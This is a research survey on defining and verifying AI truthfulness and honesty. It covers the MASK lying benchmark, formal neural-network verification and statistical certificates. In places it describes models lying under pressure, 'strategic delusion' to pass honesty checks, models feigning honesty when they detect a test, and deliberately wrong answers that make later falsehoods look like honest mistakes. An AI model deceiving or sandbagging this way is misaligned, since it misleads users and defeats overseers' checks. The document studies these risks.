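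Evans and colleagues say that a good method of ascribing beliefs should predict how the system behaves where it acts competently, and should correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. No one has yet found such a method. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a criterion that is easier to observe. They treat a model's answer as its belief if the model gives that answer when nothing pushes it to lie and its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also name Paris as the destination when asked for directions to the French capital.

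### Truthfulness or honesty as the target

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because B is hard to find. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one whose workings nobody can interpret. Regulators could refuse to certify systems whose beliefs can't be read, but this might rule out many designs and discourage developers from taking part.

It may also be unclear whose beliefs matter. Evans and colleagues compare a complex network of AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other employees know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not. Under a truthfulness standard, one can hold the company responsible without finding out which part of it believed what.

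Their other main worry is "strategic delusion". If training rewards both honesty and some profitable falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer might even cause this on purpose and switch the belief on only when it is useful. B would accept the resulting statements, but T would reject them.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that this problem comes from too thin a definition of honesty. They hold that an agent's act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the Earth is flat, so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector. What he tells the society is sincere, but it is part of a deception that began when he took the pill. Their account also classes Mary's reply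 as dishonest, along with negligent falsehoods, which are statements a system should have recognised as probably false.

This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by honesty, but it requires much more of an oracle. The detective was dishonest in what he did before he spoke, so an oracle would need the system's history as well as its output. It would also need information about what the listener has at stake. In another of their examples, Norma has read a forecast and believes it will not rain. She can honestly say so to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but to be honest with someone planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, she would have to add a caveat.

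N. G. Laskowski also defends honesty as the target, in the chapter *Honest AI* (2025). According to *Book Chapter*, a summary by the research group MINT, Laskowski answers the objections of Evans and colleagues with a theory on which honest AI vindicates human expectations. Related work with Nathan Robert Howard describes acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow", as quoted in University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026). Laskowski also argues that an AI system that meets such human expectations is thereby aligned, meaning it acts on the right human values.

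Laskowski discusses the case of a man in Belgium who died by suicide after a chatbot confirmed that his death would reduce his carbon footprint. Laskowski counts the chatbot's statement as dishonest even if true, because human norms forbid giving such information to someone in crisis. If true, the statement would still satisfy a truth specification. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree that the statement could be dishonest, but think this depends on the chatbot's role, which is unclear for current AI systems. They also argue that honesty is not enough for alignment, since it is sometimes right to lie, for instance to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

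Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rest a safety argument on honesty and define it without asking what the system believes. Their proposed system contains a Predictor, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability. The Predictor is honest insofar as it approximates

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, a set of probabilities fixed before any data come in, and Dₙ is a fixed collection of n training records. Honest predictions can be wrong, because the data may be sparse or the prior poor, but their effects on the world must play no part in choosing them. To keep the Predictor from repeating what people say, developers would record most text as "this source claimed X" and have the Predictor estimate separately whether X is true.

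Pₙ is attractive to anyone writing a specification because the prior and the data determine it, so nobody has to know what is true. But calculating Pₙ exactly is usually intractable, so a verifier could not simply use it in place of T.

The safety argument starts from the idea that a Predictor could help bring about the harms in question only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions, so Bengio and colleagues see no reason to expect training to favour such a pattern. They prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion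 and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The safety argument therefore depends on C and R being small, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that they are.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is making a model's outputs reflect what it internally believes. The Predictor might hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, but they maintain that their bound does not require a full solution. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object that a system built to have no agency cannot be honest, only reliable, like a calculator. This is mostly an objection to the word "honest", since the reliability they recommend is reliability in reporting Pₙ.

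A verifier's choice between truthfulness and honesty as the target depends largely on which function someone can write. If there is a formula or a good table for T, truthfulness is easier to check, and a system can't pass the check through strategic delusion. Without T, a tester can at least compare a model's outputs on different occasions.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren and colleagues built MASK to make that comparison. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a fact the testers know, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). A human-written "pressure prompt" then gives the model a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal.

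The testers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact. Another language model extracts what each answer asserts, and a program compares the results. A lie is an answer under pressure that contradicts the belief. Accuracy is scored separately by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model that believes a myth and still asserts it under pressure is honest but inaccurate.

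Of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. No model whose full results they show was openly honest in more than 46 percent, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). According to a forum post about the work, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, other versions of the honesty score correlated less strongly with computation, so the researchers are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

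Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring in 86.4 percent of cases. GPT-4o was also asked, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answer had been honest. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6 percent of the time.

Later scores are much higher. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, the best score is about 96 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning has 95 percent. These scores are the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so they include evasions and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. A model that never answered would score 100 percent. A reader's comment on *The MASK Benchmark* proposes counting only the cases in which a model lied or was honest. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 63 percent in the original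 results, and most other models score well below 50 percent.

The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* reads the newer scores as a sign that more capable models lie less, though it warns that very capable ones might recognise a test and pretend to be honest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a 2026 rerun on seven newer models, with mixed results. Most of the seven fit the old pattern, in which accuracy rises with computation and honesty does not. Two were among the most accurate and also far more honest than the trend predicts. The preview leaves the names and scores for a later post, so it is too early to say what sets those two apart.

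MASK's notion of a lie is also debatable. Lying requires an intention to deceive, which Ren and colleagues build into the scenarios but do not test for in the model. Scale Labs reports that about half of the prompts in the disinformation category, and 15 to 25 percent in the others, openly ask the model to contradict what it believes. A model that complies may be following an instruction to write false text. Doing so for a press release is still bad, but it is not obviously a lie to the person who asked for it. MASK also does not count deception by omission, so Mary would pass.

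### When a false output is evidence of dishonesty

A false output alone is weak evidence of dishonesty, because ignorance explains it equally well. It becomes much stronger evidence if the tester keeps only questions that the system has already answered correctly in neutral conditions. The system appears to have no false beliefs about those questions, and a system that states a falsehood it doesn't believe is not honest.

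Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and guesses the other 200. About 100 of its answers will be false without any dishonesty. If the tester asks everything three times and keeps only the questions that the model gets right each time, and if each guess is a fresh coin toss, about 25 of the guessed questions survive. In a later test on the remaining 825, guessing would produce only 12 or 13 falsehoods. If the model states 300, it must have some other reason. (Repetition is useless if the software always picks the highest-scoring text, because a lucky guess then comes out the same every time. Related questions are a better check in that case.)

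The tester must also ensure that the new prompt does not change what the model believes or is able to do. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence, since these might reasonably persuade a model. A long, complicated prompt may cause mistakes rather than lies, which a tester can check for with an equally complicated prompt that offers no reason to lie. In one of their experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of the small model Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percent. The instruction contained no facts, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lies it prevented.

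With a verifier, one could extend this from a list of questions to a region. Let K be a set of questions and C a set of contexts that might tempt a system to lie, such as a client who is hoping for a smaller tax bill. The verifier would first have to prove that the system answers every question in K correctly when asked plainly, and then check the same questions in every context:

∀q ∈ K: T(q, f(q)) = 1

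∀q ∈ K, ∀c ∈ C: T(q, f(c, q)) = 1

If the first statement holds and the second fails, the counterexample is a question the system can answer and a context in which it answers that question falsely. Neither statement mentions belief, but both need T, so the method works for multiplication but not for unemployment policy. The method also relies on the system answering plain questions correctly whenever it can. If the system deliberately gives a wrong answer to the plain question, that question is left out of K, and the system's later falsehoods on the subject look like honest mistakes.

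## Exact proofs: correctness over regions where the world is modelled

An exact verifier can prove that outputs are true across a region if someone can compute the correct answer for every input in it. Researchers have done this in a few small worlds they could model completely. Much more often, they know the correct answer for one input and assume it also holds for nearby inputs.

### When a stable answer is a correct one

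The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness, or stability under small changes to one reference input. For a classifier f, a reference image x₀ and a radius ε, it requires

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.1, every pixel may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range.

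There is no truth function in this formula. To get from robustness to correctness, let t(x) be the true label of image x, and add two premises:

f(x₀) = t(x₀)

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ t(x) = t(x₀)

Then f(x) = f(x₀) = t(x₀) = t(x) for any x in the region. A verifier proves the first equality. The second depends on the reference image being labelled correctly, and the third is usually assumed.

Labels can be wrong even for simple images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* presents an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as a case of imperfect data. The image is labelled 7, but the network in the study provably classifies it as a 1. If a reference image's label is wrong and the network outputs that label, a proof of robustness guarantees the same mistake across the whole region.

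The third equality must fail somewhere if ε is large enough. Every image lies within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image, so a classifier that was robust at radius 0.5 around both a 3 and a 5 would have to give the grey image both labels. Smaller regions avoid this contradiction, but they can still contain images of a different digit.

### Small changes that alter the truth

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for such images. In one example, changing 20 of an image's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly robust classifiers still classify it as a 3.

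The researchers used a program to alter MNIST digits. For each digit, it searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the original within the permitted change per pixel. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70 percent of the labels agreed on a new digit.

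With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the program succeeded on 21 percent of its images and the researcher on 26 percent. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 percent and the researcher on 88 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had certified at radius 0.4. For 87 percent of the MNIST test images, a proof guaranteed that the network would keep giving the test label under any change within that radius. On the 100 images that the program had altered, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time, but its answer matched the human label only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images, it matched 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct and the network was as stable as the proof guaranteed, but it kept its answer on images whose true label had changed.

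These images were designed to break the assumption, so the 12 percent figure is weak evidence of the network's accuracy on a typical image in the region. Random changes of the same size usually leave a digit readable. But a proof over a region is supposed to cover the worst case, and there these proofs guaranteed a wrong answer.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the program's successful alterations of size 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while a network built for robustness agreed only 8 percent of the time. The robust network had scored 60 percent against attacks of the same size when the correct label was assumed never to change.

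A smaller radius helps, but the safe radius differs between images because some are closer than others to becoming a different digit. One could also replace the pixel distance with a measure of similarity that ideally places any two images of the same digit closer together than any two images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given one labelled example of each digit, a program could use the distance to label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Defining the right regions this way therefore requires already having the truth function.

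### Tiling a modelled world

The correct label is known only at the centre of a robustness region. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, wanted a correct answer for every input, and they obtained one by modelling where the inputs come from. Their specification has three parts:

- a state space S, which contains every relevant state of the world
- an observation process g, which gives the set of inputs g(s) that a state s can produce
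- a ground-truth function λ, which gives the correct output λ(s) for each state

In the test case, the world contains a straight road and a camera, and the state consists of the camera's sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle. The observation process is the geometry that turns this state into a 32 by 32 pixel image. The network has to recover the offset and angle from the image. Computing them from the image alone is difficult, which is why someone would train a network to do it, but reading them off the state is trivial.

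There are infinitely many camera positions, so a program cannot check them one at a time. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, works on small patches instead:

1. Divide the state space into cells that together cover all of it. The images that a cell can produce form a tile in the space of inputs.
2. For each cell i, find a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ on the correct output.
3. Find a box that contains the whole tile, in the form of a range of brightness for each pixel.
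4. Use a verifier to find a lower bound l′ᵢ and an upper bound u′ᵢ on the network's output over that box.
5. Compute the largest error that these bounds allow:

eᵢ = max(u′ᵢ − lᵢ, uᵢ − l′ᵢ)

Suppose the offset in one cell runs from 10.0 to 10.1, and the verifier shows that the network's answers all lie between 9.4 and 10.9. The network can overestimate by at most 10.9 − 10.0 = 0.9 and underestimate by at most 10.1 − 9.4 = 0.7, so its error in that cell is at most 0.9. The largest such bound over all cells holds for every image the modelled camera can take.

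The box in the third step comes from following each pixel's line of sight. As the camera moves within a cell, the point that the pixel shows sweeps across part of the road, and the darkest and brightest points in that part give the pixel's range. The box also contains images that no camera position produces, which can make the bound larger than necessary but never too small.

Yang and Rinard let the offset vary from −40 to 40 units, where a unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and the angle from −60 to 60 degrees. They divided this space into cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which gave 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. For each tile, they solved four optimisation problems to find the smallest and largest value of each of the network's two outputs. The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

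Yang and Rinard proved that the network's offset estimate is never wrong by more than 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) and its angle estimate never by more than 7.13 degrees. For 99 percent of the state space, the offset bound was below 2.65 units (about 13 centimetres). When they sampled camera positions, they found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so much of the worst-case bound reflects real mistakes by the network. Even a perfect network would get a bound as wide as a cell, because the method compares ranges of answers, so smaller cells give tighter bounds.

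Written as a truth specification, the result is that every answer is true to within the stated tolerance. The proof doesn't need to assume that the truth stays constant across a region, because each cell has its own bounds, and it uses no human labels.

The guarantee depends on the model of the world. The modelled road has lines of fixed brightness under a black sky, with no shadows or other vehicles. A photograph of a real road may fall outside every box, and the proof gives no bound for it. A program can check this while the system is running by looking up all the boxes that contain the new image. It returns the largest of their error bounds, or reports that no box contains the image.

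Some later benchmarks replace the geometry with a second neural network that generates the images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. This makes realistic scenes possible without a formula for them. However, the "true" distance is only the one the generator was given. If the generator draws vehicles too close and the estimator has learned to compensate, the proof succeeds but the estimates for real photographs are wrong.

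### More variables, and questions without a state space

If each of d state variables needs k steps, there are kᵈ tiles, so each new variable multiplies the count by k. Adding the camera's height to the road example, in 100 steps, would raise the count from 960,000 to 96 million. If each tile took as long as before, the same 40 processors would need about two months. Adding the sun's position, in another 100 steps, would raise that to about 17 years. Larger cells would reduce the count, but in Yang and Rinard's experiments the total time rose again once cells were wider than about 0.2, because each optimisation problem became harder. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few state variables and an observation process that can be modelled precisely.

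For questions about the world at large, an input may be compatible with several states, which is a more basic problem that faster computers would not solve. In that case, Tiler measures the network's error against the state that makes it largest. If two camera positions 10 units apart produced the same image, no network could guarantee an error below 5 units for that image.

For the question of when a certain woman was born, one could define a state space with one state for each year from 1800 to 1900. But the prompt is the same in every state, because the wording of the question doesn't depend on the answer. Any year in the range could therefore be correct, and the best that any system could guarantee is an error of at most 50 years, by always answering 1850. To improve on this, the specification's author would have to remove the states with the wrong birth year, which requires knowing the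 right one.

The method can work for text when the prompt contains what the answer depends on. In the multiplication region, the state is the pair of numbers, and the prompt contains both. A program could also invent facts about fictional people, write a passage stating those facts and ask the model about it. The correct answers would be known by construction, but a proof would show only that the model answers questions about such passages correctly.

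### Rules from experts, physics and files

In the aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu, the networks replace a large table of advice that the developers had computed in advance. Each network has 300 neurons and scores every possible piece of advice, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score. The rule about an aircraft approaching from directly ahead therefore becomes the numerical condition that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest.

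Kaulen and colleagues list ten such properties, though Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. The competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

The properties are necessary for good advice but not sufficient. A network could satisfy all of them and still advise a left turn where the table advises a right turn. A verifier could instead compare a network with the table across the whole input range, given a rule for the values between the table's entries. This specification would be much stronger but would inherit any error in the developers' assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond.

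Another of the competition's benchmarks takes its rules from physics. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the specification limits how far each prediction may violate the grid's constraints. For example, the net power at each point in the grid must equal the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it. Checking this doesn't require knowing the best solution. A prediction that passes is workable to within the tolerance, although there may be a cheaper way to run the grid.

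A third benchmark, from databases, is the "learned index", a network that predicts where a record is in a sorted file. The specification limits how far off the prediction may be. The stored data are a perfect oracle because the predictions are about the file itself.

### Specifications mined from the network

When nobody can write the specification, researchers can try to extract it from the trained network. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a "chicken-egg problem" in which people use machine learning because they cannot define precisely what they want, but need a precise definition to verify the result. Geng, Wang and colleagues propose learning the specification as well.

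Their method uses activation patterns. In the networks they study, each internal neuron is either active for a given input, with an output above zero, or inactive, with an output of exactly zero. A pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, from 2022, finds a pattern for each digit by running the training images of that digit through the network. With a threshold of 0.99, a neuron goes on the active list if at least 99 percent of the images activate it, and on the inactive list if at most 1 percent do. For a digit d, the verifier then tries to prove

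∀x: x follows the pattern for d ⇒ f(x) = d

An image can follow a pattern without being close to any training image, so these regions can be much larger than the usual neighbourhoods. In the 2022 experiments on MNIST, a verified pattern covered up to 84 percent of the test images, whereas verified neighbourhoods of the training images covered none.

The paper also counts how many of the 10,000 test images follow each pattern. Adding up its figures for all ten digits gives these totals:

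| Threshold | Images that follow the pattern for their own digit | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The last column shows how such a proof can go wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern for 0 as a 0. If an image of a 6 also follows that pattern, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it. Lower thresholds make the patterns stricter, which excludes most of these cases but also most of the images.

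A proof of this kind is not by itself evidence of truth. If the developers had swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout the training data, the internal neurons could behave exactly as before, with only the last layer changed. The same pattern would then yield a valid proof that the network calls every image of that type a 7. Only the count of labelled images connects a pattern to the truth. At a threshold of 0.99, about 0.3 percent of the matches in the table were with the wrong digit. That is useful evidence, but it comes entirely from a sample of labelled images, not from the verifier.

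The 2024 work enlarges the regions by removing unnecessary conditions. One of its algorithms starts with a strict pattern, removes the condition on one neuron at a time, and keeps each change if the verifier can still complete the proof. Geng and colleagues illustrate the gains on ACAS Xu, using the set of inputs that produce the advice "weak left" in a head-on encounter. Verified neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23 percent of that set. A pattern learned from the whole set covered 26.36 percent, and removing unnecessary neurons from the pattern raised this to 32.43 percent.

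They suggest that a pattern covering all the data of a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. It would define what the network treats as a member of the class, which would help people understand the network and flag inputs unlike those it has learned to handle. It would not show whether the network's concept matches the real one, which the truth specification was meant to establish.

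### What exact verifiers handle in 2026

Most of the results so far date from 2019 to 2024, and the tools have improved since. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The difficulty of a verification problem depends on the region and the type of network as well as on size. The competition's largest network, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, therefore does not show that verifiers are close to handling language models, and some of its problems involve changes to a single pixel. Language models use the transformer architecture, whose operations are harder to bound than those of simpler networks. The transformers in the competition's image classification benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000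 parameters. Their designers cut them to two or three layers, and according to the 2025 description they classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The regions allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range.

Research on faster algorithms often uses small problems too. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) speed up branch and bound, which splits a problem until each piece is easy to prove. They noticed that each further split nearly always brings a piece closer to being proved, so their program can skip ahead several splits instead of testing after every one. This reduced the average time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 problems, all from MNIST and another collection of small images.

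For specifying truth, the larger change has been in the specification language. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties involving several networks or several uses of the same network. Version 2.0 supports both, and every main-track benchmark is now available in it. In principle, a verifier can therefore check rules that link a network's answers to different questions.

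An exact proof also depends on exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. For 2026 they fixed the software that re-runs each counterexample. If a counterexample violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not count it as proof that another tool was wrong. Borderline cases can still depend on how a program rounds. A small margin would normally be enough for a truth specification with a tolerance, such as "within 13 centimetres".

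### Regions of text

Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. To apply the same tools to language, researchers use an embedding, a function that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A region is then a box in the space of these numbers.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two uses of such regions. In one, a small network has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, because proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer correctly. In the other, it has to recognise requests for medical advice. They tried several ways of drawing boxes around the known questions, and measured how many boxes a verifier could prove and how many new variations of the questions fell inside the boxes. For the questions about human identity, a verifier called ERAN gave these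 results:

| Regions | Share that the verifier proved | Share of new variations inside the regions |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny cube around each question | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| A cube ten times as wide | 0% | 38.47% |
| A box around each question and versions of it with altered words | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One large box around nearly all the questions | 0% | 50.91% |

For medical questions, the verifier proved 97.86 percent of the tiny cubes, but the cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new variations. The boxes built from altered wordings contain many more sentences, and using Marabou, an exact verifier, raised the share of boxes proved from 1.80 to 11.69 percent. Casadio and colleagues raised the share further by training the network on these boxes.

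Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and the embedding can't be inverted to list the sentences that do fall inside. Sentences in the same box may differ in meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase this produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in a verified box, the network provably treats them alike and is wrong about the second.

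The competition's text benchmark uses the same approach, with 1,080 boxes in a space of 30 dimensions. The verifier analyses only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that produces the embeddings. A change to the language model can therefore move a sentence out of its box even though the classifier stays the same.

These networks only sort questions into two types, which is easier than answering them. Some of the altered wordings that Casadio and colleagues used add a negation. This does not affect the sorting, since "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" are both about identity, but it could make a truth specification require a false answer. "Is it safe to take these painkillers with wine?" and "Is it unsafe to take these painkillers with wine?" differ by two letters and are both requests for medical advice, but their correct answers are opposite. If they shared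 a box, a proof that the model gives the same yes-or-no answer throughout the box would guarantee that one of its answers is false.

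## Statistical certificates: bounds on how often outputs pass an oracle

Exact verifiers cannot handle large language models, so researchers who want guarantees about them usually settle for a weaker statement. Instead of proving that an oracle D accepts the output for every input in a region, they draw prompts at random from a stated distribution μ and put a lower bound L on the share of outputs that D accepts:

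Pr[D(x, f(x)) = 1] ≥ L, where x is drawn from μ

This bound comes from a sample, so it holds only with a chosen confidence, usually 95 percent.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons for the change besides scale. Exact verifiers need a network's weights, and companies keep the weights of many leading models secret. Even a fast exact verifier would be of limited use, because such a huge set of prompts almost certainly contains some failure. The verifier would nearly always report that the property does not hold everywhere, whether the model fails on one prompt in a million or on half of them.

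Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, also use sampling, but to test whether a person or a machine understands a subject. Their standard allows some wrong answers and some "I don't know", but requires a passing grade overall and no "ridiculous answers". To be certain that someone meets this standard, an examiner would have to ask every question in the subject, so the paper uses random questions and confidence bounds instead.

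A statistical bound is guaranteed only for the distribution from which the prompts were drawn. A bound for prompts drawn uniformly from a template may not hold for the prompts that users prefer, and it gives no protection against someone who searches for failures.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The usual method is one that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from μ, and D accepts k of the outputs. The lower end of the two-sided 95 percent interval is the acceptance rate L at which k or more acceptances would have a probability of only 2.5 percent:

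Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The upper end U is the rate at which k or fewer acceptances would have a probability of 2.5 percent. If D accepts all 250 outputs in a sample of 250, the sum has only one term:

L²⁵⁰ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/250) ≈ 0.985

The tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that D accepts at least 98.5 percent of the outputs. One rejection in the sample would lower the bound to 97.8 percent. If D accepted half the sample, the interval would run from about 44 to 56 percent.

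The formula does not include the size of the region, so 250 sampled prompts give the same bound whether the region contains a million prompts or a quadrillion. But if the region has a billion equally likely prompts, a bound of 98.5 percent allows nearly 15 million rejected outputs. Raising the bound to 99.9 percent requires about 3,700 tested prompts without a rejection.

### Correcting for an oracle that accepts falsehoods

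The bound concerns D, not truth. Let e be the share of prompts on which D accepts a false output. Every accepted output is either true or one of these mistakes, so

Pr[T(x, f(x)) = 1] ≥ Pr[D(x, f(x)) = 1] − e ≥ L − e

If e is 3 percent and all 250 outputs pass, at least 95.5 percent of outputs are true. With more prompts and no rejections, L approaches 100 percent, but the bound on truth never rises above 97 percent. More samples only measure more precisely how often D accepts. (If D also rejects true outputs on a share r of prompts, the upper bound on truth becomes U + r.)

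An oracle's developers may instead report β, the share of false outputs that it accepts. In that case, the share of true outputs is at least

(L − β) / (1 − β)

With L at 98.5 percent and β at 20 percent, this gives about 98.2 percent. More samples would push it towards 100, because an oracle that rejects four falsehoods in five would eventually reject some if the model produced any. But β must be accurate for the falsehoods that the model under test produces. If the model learned its birth years from the same encyclopedia that the oracle uses, the oracle accepts every error they share. On those errors β is 1, and the formula gives no bound. Training a model to satisfy D can also raise β.

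Someone therefore has to measure the oracle's errors on the model's own outputs. Suppose experts check 250 randomly chosen outputs and find that all are true and that D accepts them all. The same calculation as before shows that e is at most about 1.5 percent. The developers then run D on 100,000 more prompts without a rejection, which raises L to 99.996 percent. The resulting lower bound on the rate of true outputs is 98.5 percent, the same as the experts' 250 verdicts would have given without D. An automatic oracle can still find failures with little effort, but the experts would have to check more outputs to improve the guarantee.

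### Questions drawn from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between entries, such as a link labelled "actor" from the television character Chandler Bing to Matthew Perry. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) use such graphs to write questions and mark the answers. One graph, Wikidata5m, has 5 million entries from Wikipedia. The other, PrimeKG, covers about 17,000 diseases and the drugs, genes and symptoms connected with them.

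For Wikidata5m, a program builds each prompt as follows:

1. It picks a random path of links from a fixed starting entry. The path from Chandler Bing through "actor" to "birth date" leads to 19 August 1969.
2. It turns the path into a question, choosing at random among the synonyms for each entry and link.
3. It adds text about the entries on the path. In the harder version it shuffles this text and includes a distractor, which is text about an entry that the same kind of link also reaches but that isn't on the path.
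4. It adds two worked examples and a list of possible answers, and asks the model to choose one and give a short reason.

A typical starting entry yields more than 10¹⁵ different questions. Chaudhary and colleagues drew 250 prompts for each certificate and used the Clopper-Pearson method at 95 percent confidence. They produced certificates for 50 starting entries in Wikidata5m and for nine types of medical question in PrimeKG, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. Each certificate took 10 to 20 minutes. The average intervals for some of the models, in percent, were:

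| Model | Wikidata5m, plain | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG, plain | PrimeKG, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89 | 64–75 | 97–100 | 92–98 |
| GPT-4o | 80–89 | 62–74 | 97–100 | 85–95 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66 | 33–45 | 93–98 | 75–85 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 50–63 | 33–45 | 91–97 | 84–92 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 30–41 | 22–33 | 43–56 | 39–52 |

On Wikidata5m, the whole interval with distractors was below the interval without them for every model except the smallest. An ordinary test with 50 fixed questions per certificate and no distractors would not have shown this drop. On the medical questions, Phi-3 (14B) scored 98 percent on that test and Llama 3.2 (11B) scored 97 percent, but Llama's intervals were higher with distractors.

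The bounds also depend on the choice of distribution and prompt. The program draws the length of each path first, so that short paths do not dominate. Models did worse on longer paths, so sampling more short ones would have given higher bounds. In a separate experiment on plain questions, asking the smaller Phi-3 (3B) to reason step by step raised its average interval from 34–46 percent to 45–57 percent.

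The oracle is a short program that looks for the number of the correct option. It ignores the model's explanation, so a model passes if it names the right drug but gives a false reason. Both the answer key and the accompanying text can repeat an error in the graph. PrimeKG has no descriptive text, so Chaudhary and colleagues generated a sentence from each link. If the graph wrongly listed a drug as a treatment for some disease, the prompt would contain the error and the oracle would count an answer as correct only if it agreed with the error.

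Such a certificate therefore bounds how often a model reads its material correctly. The published version's title, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), describes this better than the earlier title.

### Lumos

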